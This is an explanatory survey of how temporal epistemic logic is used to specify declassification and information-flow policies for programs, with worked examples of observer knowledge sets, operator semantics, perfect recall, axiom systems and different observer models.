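# Temporal Epistemic Logic and the Specification of Declassification Policies

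## Background: secrets, programs and what an observer can know

Temporal epistemic logic is a family of formal languages for stating what an agent knows and how that knowledge changes over time. Computer scientists use it to reason about distributed systems, in which each machine has information about only part of the system. Since 2011 some of them have also used it in computer security to specify exactly how much a program's outputs may reveal about the confidential data it works on.

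Most useful programs reveal something. A log-in page shows a stranger whether a guessed password is right, and a statistics office publishes averages of confidential figures. Security researchers call such a deliberate release a declassification. A release policy states what may be released, and where or when. Writing one precisely is harder than it seems. The logic of knowledge suits the task because a release policy is a claim about what someone may come to know.

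The simplest version of the problem has one observer and two classes of data, secret and public (also called high and low). The observer knows the program's code and sees the public data and everything the program outputs. Many papers use the term "attacker", although the observer only watches and reasons. Knowing the code lets the observer work backwards from an output to the secrets that could have produced it.

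### How a program leaks

Access control, the usual protection for confidential data, restricts who may open a file. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) point out in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* that it does not limit where the data goes afterwards. Balliu (2014), in *Logics for Information Flow Security*, gives the example of a hotel-booking app that needs the network, the user's location and her credit card number. The app will not work unless she grants all three permissions. She wants the card number to reach only the bank, but no combination of permissions expresses that.

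Once a program holds a secret, the crudest way to leak it is to copy it. If `pwd` contains a password and the program sends the public variable `send` over the network, then the assignment `send := pwd` gives the password away. This is a direct (or explicit) flow, and it is easy to spot. An implicit flow goes through the control structure of the program instead. Sabelfeld and Myers illustrate it with a few lines in which `h` is secret and `l` is public:

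```
h := h mod 2;
l := 0;
if h = 1 then l := 1 else skip
```

Nothing here copies `h` into `l`. The only values that `l` ever receives are the constants 0 and 1, and yet it ends up equal to the last bit of the secret. The case where `h` is even is the instructive one. The assignment `l := 1` never runs, so a monitor that watches this one run for writes to public variables under a secret condition has nothing to catch. The observer, who knows the code, sees `l = 0` and concludes that `h` was even. An assignment that did not happen has carried the information. Sabelfeld and Myers conclude that confidentiality belongs to the set of all possible runs of a program, a run being one complete execution, and that no single run has it or lacks it. (The literature's word for such a requirement is hyperproperty.)

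A loop can leak the whole secret instead of one bit. Balliu's version sets `send` to 0 and then, as long as `pwd` is greater than 0, adds one to `send` and subtracts one from `pwd`. When the loop stops, `send` holds the whole password. This is too slow to be practical for a long secret, because the number of steps grows with the value of the password, but Balliu notes that standard techniques extract the secret bit by bit in reasonable time. A program can also leak a secret without a visible test on it. In an example from *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis*, the program writes a 1 at position `secret` in an array of zeros, then scans the array and reports where it found the 1.

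### Noninterference, and why working systems break it

The classic requirement that excludes all of these programs is noninterference. A program satisfies it if an observer can never tell apart two runs that start from the same public data and differ only in their secrets. The idea comes from Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), which requires that what one group of users does has no effect on what another group can see. Menz, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional security definitions for higher-order where declassification*, describe noninterference as the strictest form of the guarantee that secrets stay out of what an attacker sees.

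The parity program above violates noninterference, since `h = 4` leaves `l` at 0 and `h = 5` leaves it at 1. The program `if h then l := 1 else l := 1` satisfies noninterference, even though it branches on a secret, because both branches do the same thing. Noninterference constrains only a program's behavior, so it is a good standard for judging cruder checks. Balliu gives the example of a type system that rejects the harmless second program because it assigns to a public variable under a secret condition.

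Noninterference also excludes much software that people want. Sabelfeld and Sands observe in *Declassification* that a password check, the computation of an average salary and the purchase of information all violate it.

A user types "tulip" in two runs of a password check. The stored password is "tulip" in the first run and "maple" in the second, so the program admits her in the first and turns her away in the second. The runs differ only in the secret, and the observer can tell them apart. A password check must distinguish such runs to be useful. Even a refusal reveals that the password is not "tulip".

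The salary program also lets one person's secret pay affect a public output. Salaries of 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000 average 40,000. If the last one rises to 80,000, the published average rises to 50,000.

A program that releases a publisher's article after payment reveals the entire secret, the article's text. If that text differs between two runs, the paying reader sees a different text in each. The publisher accepts this as long as the program releases the text only after payment.

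None of the three is a bug, but noninterference allows no exceptions, so a checker built on it would flag them all, just as it would flag a program that mails the password file to a stranger.

### Declassification and its four questions

Permitting a release is easy. The difficulty, according to Sabelfeld and Sands, is ensuring that an attacker cannot use the release mechanism to extract more than its designers intended. An average over a thousand employees is fairly harmless, but an average over one employee discloses that person's value. A log-in routine could leak another secret along with its yes-or-no answer, and a flaw in the purchase program could let a reader see part of the article before paying.

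Sabelfeld and Sands reviewed the many definitions of secure release then in circulation and sorted them by the question that each one answers.

A declassification policy can specify *what* the observer may learn. It might permit the parity of a secret number and nothing more about it, or at most four digits of a credit card number. Some such policies limit only how many bits the observer may learn.

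A declassification policy can restrict *where* in the system the release may happen. The permitted location is often a place in the code, such as one marked statement, with the guarantee that nothing escapes anywhere else. It can also be a route between security levels, so that secret data reaches the public only through a component meant to vet it.

A declassification policy can specify when a secret may be released. A vendor may release a software key after confirming payment. Menz and colleagues give the example of conference software that may publish the list of accepted papers only after the committee has made all its decisions.

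Declassification policies can restrict who controls the release of information. One approach lets only the owner of the data declassify it. Another, called robust declassification, requires that an attacker who can interfere with the system learn no more than one who only watches.

A policy that limits how much each release reveals can still leak the whole secret if it doesn't restrict who chooses what is released. Suppose the credit card policy lets each purchase reveal four digits for the shop's records but doesn't restrict who picks them. An attacker who asks for a different four each time has all sixteen after four purchases, even though every release complied with the policy.

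### Knowledge as the set of secrets still possible

Comparing what a program reveals with what a policy permits requires a measure of what the observer knows. The prevailing measure is the set of all secret values that remain possible given what the observer has seen so far. *Gradual Release* (Askarov and Sabelfeld, 2007) defined knowledge this way to state a policy about where releases may happen. In the paper's example, a program adds two secret numbers and the public result is 10. The observer's knowledge is then the set of all pairs that sum to 10, such as (1, 9), (2, 8) and (3, 7).

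A slightly longer program shows how the set changes over time. Let the secret `h` be one of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and let the program output first the remainder and then the quotient of `h` divided by 2:

```
out(h mod 2);
out(h div 2)
```

| Secret `h` | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose that `h` is 2. Before any output, the observer knows only the range of `h`, so the knowledge set is {0, 1, 2, 3}. The program outputs 0. Only the secrets 0 and 2 lead to a first output of 0, so the set becomes {0, 2}. Then the program outputs 1. That output alone would fit 2 or 3, but the observer remembers the first output, which excluded 3. The set is now {2}, so the observer knows the secret.

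Under noninterference, the set of values the observer considers possible must remain {0, 1, 2, 3}, whatever the value of `h`. A policy that releases only the parity of `h` lets the observer learn whether the secret is in {0, 2} or {1, 3}. For `h = 2`, the set may therefore shrink to {0, 2} but no further. Outputting the remainder complies with this policy, while outputting the quotient violates it. If the policy instead releases the whole secret after a payment, the program may also output the quotient once the payment has been made. The sets are the same as before, but compliance now depends on when they shrink, so a language for such policies must express time as well as knowledge.

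The vocabulary here trips up almost every new reader: a smaller set means more knowledge. The full set {0, 1, 2, 3} stands for complete ignorance and {2} for complete knowledge. Askarov and Sabelfeld call the set "knowledge" and then warn that it really measures uncertainty. What the observer actually knows is that the values outside the set are impossible. So in this literature an observer who is learning has a "knowledge" that shrinks, and security conditions seem to point the wrong way. To say that the observer learns no more than the parity, one writes that the knowledge set must *contain* the set that the policy leaves open:

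knowledge set ⊇ {0, 2}

This holds after the output of the remainder, because the two sets are equal. It fails after the quotient, because {2} does not contain 0. Naumann (2026), in *Assuming You Knew*, treats what the observer learns from an output as the difference between the set before it and the set after it. The observer learns from the remainder that `h` is neither 1 nor 3, and from the quotient that it is not 0 either.

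The set also does not show how likely each of its members is. A wrong guess at a four-digit PIN reduces the observer's candidates only from 10,000 to 9,999, but if half of all customers choose the same PIN, a guess that rules it out reveals far more than this reduction suggests. Naumann remarks that the safety of a password check depends largely on the length and distribution of the passwords, and that when there are few possible passwords, even a handful of permitted guesses reveals too much.

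### Two lines of work that met in 2011

Philosophers defined knowledge in terms of possibilities long before anyone applied the idea to program outputs. Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, goes back to G. H. von Wright's work of 1951 and Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* of 1962. In the standard account, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every situation that the agent cannot rule out. Computer scientists added operators for time and applied the combined logic to systems of many communicating agents. The usual reference is *Reasoning about Knowledge* (1995), by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi. In an early application to security, Burrows, Abadi and Needham built BAN logic to analyse how the parties to a protocol come to trust one another's identity. There was no satisfactory account of what its formulas meant until the 2000s.

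Language-based security, the study of information flow in program code, developed separately. Balliu traces it back to Bell and La Padula's 1973 model, under which nobody may read data above their own clearance or write data below it. Denning and Denning then proposed checking programs for illegal flows before running them. Also in the 1970s, Cohen defined notions close to what are now called noninterference and declassification. Goguen and Meseguer later gave noninterference its name, and Volpano and Smith then connected the definition to the checks by proving that a program that passes a suitable type system satisfies noninterference. By the 2000s, researchers trying to define acceptable release repeatedly appealed to the attacker's "knowledge" but did not use the existing logic of knowledge.

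Balliu, Dam and Le Guernic (2011), in *Epistemic Temporal Logic for Information Flow Security*, applied temporal epistemic logic to information flow security. They criticised earlier work, including their own, for mixing the policy, the programming language and the method of enforcement, which often made it unclear what property a given check enforced. They took a small language with an output statement and treated two points in the program's runs as the same to the observer if the outputs up to those points were the same. A formula of temporal epistemic logic can then state which secrets must remain possible for the observer, and until when. They wrote noninterference and several declassification policies as such formulas, and argued that each is equivalent to a definition stated directly in terms of runs. The policies cover what is declassified, where and when, but not who controls the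 release, because their observer only watches, and Sabelfeld and Sands had already noted that robustness holds trivially when no attacker interferes.

Fifteen years later the approach is widely used. Naumann calls it "established and influential" but adds that a robust general framework "remains elusive".

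## How the logic works: time, possibility and knowledge

A release policy concerns both what the observer knows and when, so temporal epistemic logic has two kinds of operators. The temporal operators G, F, U and W follow one run of a program forwards in time. The epistemic operators K and L hold the observer's evidence fixed and range over all the runs that could have produced it. Most of the difficulty in the logic comes from combining the two kinds.

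### Points and groups

Every formula is true or false at a point, which is a run together with a moment in it. The two-output program, which outputs the remainder and then the quotient of `h` divided by 2, has four runs, one for each possible secret. Each run has three moments (before the first output, between the outputs, and after the second), so there are twelve points.

The observer sees only the trace, the sequence of outputs so far, and cannot distinguish two points with the same trace. The twelve points therefore fall into seven groups, which Balliu and colleagues call epochs. The four starting points share the empty trace and form one group. After the first output there are two groups, because the runs with `h = 0` and `h = 2` have the trace "0" while those with `h = 1` and `h = 3` have the trace "1". After the second output all four traces differ, so each point is its own group.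 The knowledge set at a point contains the secrets of all runs that pass through its group.

Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, use a more general model called the interpreted system. It allows any number of agents, which need not be people. They find it useful to ascribe knowledge even to the wires in a computer. Each agent has a local state, which holds the information the agent has at that moment. The environment also has a state, which covers what no agent has, such as messages still in transit. Together, these states form a global state. A run assigns a global state to each of the times 0, 1, 2 and so on, and an interpreted system is a set of runs plus a record of which basic facts are true at each point. An agent cannot distinguish two points if its local state is the same at both.

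A program fits this model with a single agent, the observer, whose local state is the trace, and an environment whose state is the execution so far. Balliu and colleagues point out that K then means the same as it does in the standard model, so general results about interpreted systems also apply to observers of programs. Runs in an interpreted system never end, so the last state of a program that stops repeats forever.

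### When a formula is true

Some basic formulas compare current values, as in "x = 5", and others concern a variable's initial value, as in "h was 2". The second sort is needed to describe secrets, because the programs of Balliu and colleagues take no input while they run, so every secret is an initial value. If a program executes `h := 0` and then outputs `h`, the observer learns the current value of `h` but nothing about the secret. No formula mentions an output, since outputs matter only through their effect on the groups.

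Larger formulas come from "and", "not" and the operators. Let φ and ψ be any formulas. At a given point:

- K φ (the observer knows φ) is true if φ is true at every point of the group.
- L φ (the observer considers φ possible) is true if φ is true at one point of the group at least.
- F φ is true if φ is true now or at some later moment of the same run.
- G φ is true if φ is true now and at every later moment of the same run.
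- φ U ψ is true if ψ is true now or at some later moment of the same run, and φ is true at every moment from now until then.
- φ W ψ is true if φ U ψ is true or G φ is true.

The other operators are abbreviations defined with K and U. L φ is "not K not φ", F φ is "true U φ", and G φ is "not F not φ". A program satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first point of every run.

Here are all twelve points of the two-output program, with the truth values of three formulas.

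| `h` | Trace | Knowledge set | K(h was even) | K(h was 2) | F K(h was 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | empty | {0, 1, 2, 3} | false | false | false |
| 0 | 0 | {0, 2} | true | false | false |
| 0 | 0, 0 | {0} | true | false | false |
| 1 | empty | {0, 1, 2, 3} | false | false | false |
| 1 | 1 | {1, 3} | false | false | false |
| 1 | 1, 0 | {1} | false | false | false |
| 2 | empty | {0, 1, 2, 3} | false | false | true |
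| 2 | 0 | {0, 2} | true | false | true |
| 2 | 0, 1 | {2} | true | true | true |
| 3 | empty | {0, 1, 2, 3} | false | false | false |
| 3 | 1 | {1, 3} | false | false | false |
| 3 | 1, 1 | {3} | false | false | false |

In the run with `h = 2`, the first output leaves only even secrets in the group, so K(h was even) becomes true and stays true. The second output removes the run with `h = 0`, so K(h was 2) becomes true.

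F K(h was 2) is true if K(h was 2) is true now or at some later moment. K(h was 2) is true at the last point of the run, so F K(h was 2) is already true at the start. The observer does not know this yet, because the run with `h = 0` begins in the same group and F K(h was 2) is false there. K F K(h was 2) is therefore false at the start of both runs. A formula without an outer K can be true without the observer knowing that it is.

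U and W differ in runs where the awaited event never happens. The formula "L(h was 0) U K(h was 2)" means that 0 remains possible until the observer knows that the secret was 2. It is true at the start of the run with `h = 2`. In the run with `h = 0`, the observer never learns that the secret was 2, so the formula is false. With W in place of U it is true, because 0 remains possible forever. Policies mostly need W, because "no release before payment" should not require anyone to pay.

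The program as a whole does not satisfy F K(h was 2), because the formula fails in three of its four runs. It does satisfy "for some value v, F K(h was v)", the formula that Balliu and colleagues give for an initial value that the observer can eventually deduce. The value v may differ from run to run. Since there are only finitely many values, "for some" is shorthand for a long "or" and adds nothing new to the logic.

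### The order of the operators

F K φ, K F φ and K G φ look alike, but a policy that uses the wrong one can be worthless. F K φ means that the observer knows, now or at some later time, that φ is true at that time. K F φ means that the observer knows now that φ is true or will be true later. K G φ means that the observer knows now that φ is true and will remain true.

At the start of the run with `h = 2`, F K(h was 2) is true, but K F(h was 2) is false because the observer cannot yet exclude the other three secrets. The opposite happens with the program `x := 1`, where `x` starts at 0 and there is no output. There are only two points, before and after the assignment, and both have the empty trace. `x` is eventually 1 from either point, so K F(x = 1) is true. But the observer never sees anything, so it can never rule out that the assignment has yet to happen. K(x = 1) is therefore false at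 both points, and so F K(x = 1) is false.

| Formula | Start of the run with `h = 2`; φ is "h was 2" | Start of `x := 1`; φ is "x = 1" | After the first output, `h = 2`; φ is "h was even" |
|---|---|---|---|
| F K φ | true | false | true |
| K F φ | false | true | true |
| K G φ | false | false | true |

K G φ implies both K φ and K F φ. If φ is true at every point the observer cannot distinguish from the actual one, and stays true along every run from those points, then the observer knows φ now and knows that it will be true at some time.

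A policy that forbids the observer from ever learning that the secret was 2 should be written "not F K(h was 2)", or equivalently "G not K(h was 2)". The two-output program violates this formula in the run with `h = 2`, because the observer knows the secret after the second output. The program satisfies "not K F(h was 2)", however, because that formula only requires that the observer not know at the start that the secret will turn out to have been 2.

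Longer combinations of operators are read from the outside in. For example, Balliu and colleagues use G L F(lost) for a game in which the observer can never rule out, from the outputs so far, that the player will eventually lose.

However, F sets no deadline. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes on monitoring, describes a system that shows the observer the same signal at every step unless an invisible error occurs. After an error, the signal stays the same for a while and then switches permanently to a different one. Every error eventually becomes known, so the system satisfies "always, if an error occurs, then F K(an error has occurred)". But for any fixed number of steps, there is a run in which the observer takes longer to learn of the error.

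### Why the observer's knowledge is always true

"Has the same trace as" is an equivalence relation. Every point has the same trace as itself. If one point has the same trace as another, the reverse is also true, and if two points each share a trace with a third, they share it with each other. The logic of knowledge over such a relation has the traditional name S5. It has three characteristic laws:

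- If K φ, then φ.
- If K φ, then K K φ.
- If not K φ, then K not K φ.

The first holds because the actual point belongs to its own group, so whatever is true throughout the group is true at that point. An observer therefore never knows anything false. The other two, positive and negative introspection, hold because K φ depends only on the group, so it is true either at every point of a group or at none. After the first output in the run with `h = 2`, the observer knows that the secret was even and knows that it knows this. It also knows that it does not yet know whether the secret was 2.

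Fagin and colleagues match each law to a property of the relation. The law that knowledge is true corresponds to reflexivity, and positive introspection corresponds to transitivity. Negative introspection corresponds to the relation being Euclidean, which means that if an agent at one point considers two others possible, then at either of those it considers the other possible. A relation that is both reflexive and Euclidean must also be symmetric and transitive, so positive introspection follows from the other axioms of S5.

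Philosophers have argued over these laws for decades, especially negative introspection, since people are often unaware that they don't know something. Fagin and colleagues hold that there is no one true notion of knowledge and that the right one depends on the application. For machines, the relevant notion is the one that Fagin, Halpern and Vardi call external and information-based in *What Can Machines Know?* (1986). Under this notion, an agent knows whatever follows from the information in its state, whether or not it has worked that out.

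Under this notion, an observer that knows φ, and knows that φ implies ψ, knows ψ, however long the proof. It also knows every formula that is true at all points of all systems. This property, called logical omniscience, would be absurd for people, but it is the cautious assumption for confidentiality, since a program that keeps a secret from a perfect reasoner also keeps it from a slow one. It is not cautious when somebody is required to find something out, as with Bollig's errors, because a real monitor may miss what a perfect reasoner would infer.

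### What stays known

Perfect recall means that an agent forgets nothing it has observed. *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time* (Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi, 2004) defines it through the sequence of local states the agent has passed through, leaving out immediate repetitions, so that l, l, l′, l, l becomes l, l′, l. An agent has perfect recall if this sequence is the same at any two points the agent cannot distinguish. The paper also proves that this is equivalent to a condition that is easier to use. If the agent considers a run possible now, it considered that run possible at every earlier moment, so the set of runs it considers possible can only shrink or stay the same over time.

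An observer whose local state is the whole trace has perfect recall, because the trace contains every earlier trace. An observer who remembers only the latest output does not have perfect recall. If such an observer watches the two-output program with `h = 2`, it first sees a 0. This could be the first output of a run with secret 0 or 2, or the second output of a run with secret 0 or 1, so the observer's knowledge set is {0, 1, 2}. It then sees a 1, and by the same reasoning the set becomes {1, 2, 3}. The secret 3 is possible again because the observer has forgotten the 0 that ruled it out.

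With perfect recall, knowledge about initial values is permanent. If the observer knows at some moment that the secret was initially 2, then the secret was 2 in every run that it considers possible at that moment. At any later moment of the same run, perfect recall ensures that the observer considers a run possible only if it also considered that run possible earlier. The secret was therefore 2 in all the runs that it still considers possible, so it still knows the value. In this model, clearing the variable afterwards does not undo a leak.

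Knowledge of facts that change is less durable. Let `x` start at 0 in this program:

```
x := 1;
out(1);
out(2);
x := 0
```

After the first output the observer knows that `x` is 1, since no other point has the trace "1". After the second output two points have the trace "1, 2", one before the final assignment, where `x` is 1, and one after it, where `x` is not. So the observer no longer knows that `x` is 1, even though the value doesn't change until the next step. It still knows that `x` was 1 at some time. Bollig proves that, in general, if an agent with perfect recall knows φ, then from then on it always knows that φ was true at some time.

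An observer's ignorance can also change. Witzel (2010) points out in *Characterizing perfect recall using next-step temporal operators* that "I know that I don't know p" stops being true when one learns p. Before any output, the observer of the two-output program knows that it does not know whether `h` was even. After one output it no longer knows this, although it has forgotten nothing. For machines that exchange messages, *A categorical and logical framework for iterated protocols* (2025) identifies a class of formulas about the initial values that stay true once they are true. These are the positive formulas, which assert knowledge and never deny it.

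Halpern and colleagues also study the dual of perfect recall, called no learning. An agent that does not learn never rules out a run it once considered possible. The idea goes back to Ladner and Reif's work on blindfold games, in which a player follows a fixed plan and gets no feedback. The observer of the two-output program does learn, because the first output distinguishes two runs that looked alike at the start. If a program outputs the same constant for every secret, its observer learns nothing about the secret.

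In a synchronous system, an agent can confuse two points only if they are at the same time, so it always knows how many steps have passed. For the silent program `x := 1`, F K(x = 1) was false because the observer could not tell whether the assignment had happened. A synchronous observer knows that one step has passed, so for this observer the formula is true. Balliu and colleagues compare only traces of outputs, so their observer is asynchronous. Bollig's notes and Finkbeiner and Siber's *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (2025) assume synchrony and let K range only over runs observed for the same number of steps. Bollig describes how to make a system synchronous, by adding a tick that everybody sees at every step, and how to make it asynchronous, by deleting the steps at which an agent sees nothing. Anyone who takes a formula from one paper into another has to check which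 observer it was written for.

### Axioms, and the cost of deciding validity

A formula is valid for a class of systems if it is true at every point of every system in the class. Validity tells a policy's author what follows from the assumptions alone, for instance whether one policy implies another for every possible program. (Checking one given program against a formula is a different problem with costs of its own.)

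Halpern and Vardi classified these logics in 1989 by their language and by four properties of systems: perfect recall, no learning, synchrony, and a unique initial state. The sixteen combinations of properties and six choices of language give 96 logics, half of which treat time as linear, as here. Halpern and colleagues then found a complete axiom system, meaning axioms and rules from which every valid formula follows, for each of the 48 linear-time logics that can have one.

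If neither perfect recall nor no learning is assumed, the S5 laws and the ordinary laws of time are together complete, with no axiom connecting knowledge and time. Requiring synchrony does not change this, because no formula in the language can detect it. The other assumptions each need one additional axiom. In the table, X φ means that φ is true at the next moment. Balliu and colleagues leave this operator out of their logic.

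| Assumption | Additional axiom |
|---|---|
| Perfect recall and synchrony | If K X φ, then X K φ |
| No learning and synchrony | If X K φ, then K X φ |
| No learning | If K φ U K ψ, then K(K φ U K ψ) |
| Perfect recall | If K φ and X(K ψ and not K χ), then L(K φ U (K ψ U not χ)) |

The axiom for perfect recall with synchrony means that an agent who knows what will be true at the next moment will still know it when that moment arrives. This fails without a clock. At the start of the silent program `x := 1`, the observer knows that `x` will be 1 at the next moment, because this holds both before and after the assignment. At the next moment it does not know that `x` is 1, because it cannot tell whether the assignment has run. The third axiom describes an agent that does not learn, and so can predict the whole course of its own knowledge.

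Perfect recall without a clock was difficult to axiomatise. An obvious candidate was "if K G φ, then G K φ", which means that if an agent knows φ will always be true, it will always know that φ is true. An early draft of *Reasoning About Knowledge* conjectured that this axiom would be enough. Van der Meyden refuted the conjecture in 1994, and the longer axiom in the last row replaced it. Under this axiom, if the agent knows φ now and at the next moment will know ψ but not χ, it must already consider possible a run in which it first knows φ and then knows ψ, up to a point where χ is false. If the language includes the past-time operator "since", the axiom becomes as simple as the one for no learning. It then states that an agent with perfect recall knows the course its knowledge has taken.

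Halpern and Vardi also determined how hard it is to decide whether a formula is valid. The table covers systems that may have many initial states, as programs with secrets do.

| Assumption | One agent | Several agents | Several agents, with common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither perfect recall nor no learning | polynomial memory | polynomial memory | exponential time |
| Perfect recall | double-exponential time | tower of exponentials (time) | undecidable |
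| No learning | exponential memory | tower of exponentials (memory) | undecidable |

Common knowledge of φ means that everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. No axiom system can be complete for the two undecidable cases.

The towers come from knowledge about other agents' knowledge. In an example from Bollig, a system secretly picks `h` to be 0 or 1, sends a signal that only agent a sees, and then, only if `h` is 1, sends one that only agent b sees. At that step b knows the value of `h`. Agent a does not, but a knows that b does. Under perfect recall, the height of the tower is one more than the number of times that a formula switches between agents. "Agent 1 knows that agent 2 does not know that agent 1 knows p" counts as three, so it leads to a tower of four exponentials.

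With a single observer, the count never exceeds one, however many K's the formula contains, so the worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the formula's length. If the constants were all 1, a formula of ten symbols could take 2 to the power of 1,024 steps. The problem is still decidable, and most release policies need only one observer, so they fall in the column with the lowest complexity.

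### Updating a model event by event

Temporal epistemic logic starts with all the runs and uses operators to move among them, whereas dynamic epistemic logic starts with a model of what agents know at one moment and updates it whenever an event occurs. Its formulas name the event, as in "after event e, φ". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic* gives each event a precondition and defines the formula as true if either the precondition fails or φ is true in the updated model. For the two-output program, the possible secrets are initially 0, 1, 2 and 3. The event "the program outputs 0" has the precondition that `h` is even, so the update leaves 0 and 2. The event "the program then outputs 1" requires `h` to be at least 2, so it leaves only 2. These are the same sets as before. Van Ditmarsch, van der Hoek and Ruan (2011), in *Connecting dynamic epistemic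 and temporal epistemic logics*, generalize this connection by constructing, from a starting model and a dynamic formula, an interpreted system that satisfies a translation of the formula. The dynamic approach builds in more assumptions about memory and time. *Logics of Temporal-Epistemic Actions* (2014) shows that one well-studied way of reasoning about time within it covers only models that have perfect recall and synchrony, among other properties. That excludes an observer who sees outputs but cannot count the steps between them. Dynamic formulas also describe what happens after particular events, whereas a release policy has to constrain every moment until a condition is met, which U and W express more directly.

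## Modelling the program and the observer

Checking a formula against a program requires the program's runs and a rule for what the observer sees of each run. The runs follow mechanically from the source code, but the modeller chooses the rule, and the formula does not show which one. The same program can satisfy a formula for one observer and violate it for another.

### From source code to runs

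Balliu and colleagues use a small language with `skip`, assignments, `if` and `while`, plus a statement `out(e)` that sends the value of the expression `e` to the observer. Variables take values from a finite set, and a store records their current values. An execution state consists of a store and the code left to run. Each step leads to the next execution state, and an `out` step also produces a visible event. The model of a program is the set of its complete runs, finite or infinite, one for every initial store.

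A trace function then assigns to each point what the observer has seen so far, which in the paper's main model is the sequence of outputs. The trace function therefore determines the epochs, the groups of points that the observer cannot tell apart. Modelling a different observer means changing the trace function while keeping the same runs.

In the program `x := y; out(y)`, let `x` be secret and `y` public, and let both be 0 or 1. The model has four runs:

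| Start (`x`, `y`) | After `x := y` | After `out(y)` | Final trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |

Eight of the twelve points have the empty trace. Two points, at the ends of the top and bottom runs, have the trace "1". `x` is 1 at both, so K(x = 1) is true, but `x` started as 1 in one run and as 0 in the other. The observer therefore knows the current value of `x` but has learned nothing about the secret, which is its initial value.

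Expressing this requires a basic formula about the start of the run. The formula init_x(e) is true at a point if the value `x` had at the start equals the value `e` has now. When `e` is the constant 1, this is the formula written "x was 1" above. When `e` is a variable, the formula can describe where a secret is now stored. After `l := h; out(0)`, the observer knows init_h(l), meaning that `l` holds the original secret, but does not know init_h(v) for any value v.

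These programs take no input, so every secret is an initial value and policies protect only initial values. Programs with input need a richer model. A policy about current values would reject harmless programs such as `h := 0; out(0)`. It could also accept `out(h); h := k`, where `k` is a second secret, even though this program reveals the entire initial value of `h`. After the output, the observer cannot tell whether the assignment has run, so `h` might currently hold any value.

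The formulas do not mention outputs because the same output can reveal different things in different programs. The output 7 reveals no secret if it comes from `out(7)`, but it reveals the secret value of `h` if it comes from `out(h)`. A rule about outputs would have to change with each program, while a formula about knowledge can stay the same.

### What the observer sees

The strongest trace function that Balliu and colleagues mention returns the entire execution so far, including the stores, so the observer can read the secret in the first store before the program takes a step. Every epoch then contains a single point, so K φ is equivalent to φ and no program can hide a secret from the observer.

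A more useful alternative is an observer who watches certain variables change. The program `l := h; l := 0` outputs nothing, so it is safe against an observer of outputs, but an observer who watches `l` sees the secret before the program overwrites it. Modelling this observer does not require a separate theory, because the modeller can insert `out(l)` wherever the observer could read `l` and check the altered program.

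Such models can still differ in how they treat assignments that change nothing. Suppose that `l` is already 0 when the program runs `if h then l := 0 else skip`. The variable-watching observer described by Balliu and colleagues sees a sequence of stores in which consecutive repetitions count once, so it sees no change. In *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification*, Bay and Askarov (2020) let every assignment to a public variable produce an event. Their observer sees an event only if `h` is true, and so learns the value of `h`.

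The order of events can matter too. Balliu gives the example of a program that counts from 0 to some maximum. When the counter equals the secret, the program sends "Found" on one channel, and at every other step it sends "Trying..." on another. Each channel carries the same messages whatever the secret is, so an observer who cannot tell how the messages on the two channels interleave learns nothing. An observer who sees them all in order can work out the secret by counting the "Trying..." messages that come before "Found".

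### Whether the observer sees time

Let `x` start with an unknown value in this program:

```
x := 0;
x := 1;
out(1)
```

The three points before the output all have the empty trace. At one of them `x` is 0 and at another it is 1, so the observer does not know that `x` is 0. After the output, `x` is 1, so K(x = 0) is false at every point.

If the trace also includes the number of completed steps, every point with a count of one has `x` equal to 0, so K(x = 0) is true after the first step. After the second step, the observer knows that `x` is 1, even though the program has not output anything yet.

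A clock threatens confidentiality when the time a program takes depends on a secret. In an example from Bay and Askarov, the observer sees assignments to `l`:

```
if h > 0 then skip else (skip; skip; skip);
l := 0
```

An observer without a clock sees the same event for every `h`, but one with a clock sees that the assignment comes earlier if `h` is positive. Bay and Askarov model this by attaching to each visible event a timestamp, the number of steps so far. An observer who receives only timestamps learns nothing until an event occurs, but one whose clock is always running learns that `h` is not positive before the assignment happens, because it notices that the assignment is overdue.

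Naumann attaches a "tick" event to every silent step but keeps the ticks invisible, so that observer has no clock.

Counting steps is only a rough substitute for measuring time. Balliu describes a program that copies the public variable `pub1` if a secret is true and a different public variable if it is false, and then reads `pub1` again. Both branches take the same number of steps, but if the secret is true, `pub1` is already in the processor's cache and the last read can be faster. Bay and Askarov call their step counter "admittedly academic" for a similar reason.

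### How much the observer remembers

The default observer remembers every output. Balliu and colleagues also mention a weak observer who remembers only the latest one. The difference matters when a program reveals a secret in pieces. Let `h` and `k` be secret bits, and let `xor` yield 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are equal:

```
out(k);
out(h xor k)
```

Suppose the outputs are 0 and then 1. An observer who remembers both knows that `k` is 0 and that `h` differs from it, so `h` is 1. An observer who remembers only the latest output sees a 1 that could equally well be the value of `k`, and so learns nothing about `h`.

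An observer who remembers the last two outputs learns `h` from this program, but a third secret bit, `m`, would defeat it too. If the program outputs `k`, then `m`, and finally the `xor` of all three bits, the observer needs all three outputs. For any fixed number of remembered outputs, a program can split the secret into one piece more. Perfect recall is therefore the cautious assumption for confidentiality. (Observers who forget become useful when a policy withdraws a permission.)

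### Whether silence counts

Let `h` be 0 or 1 in this program:

```
while h do skip;
out(1)
```

If `h` is 0, the program skips the loop and outputs 1, and the observer knows that `h` was 0. If `h` is 1, the loop runs forever without output, so the trace remains empty. The epoch of the empty trace includes the start of the run with `h = 0`, so the observer never knows that `h` was 1, however long it waits. The program therefore satisfies "G not K(h was 1)".

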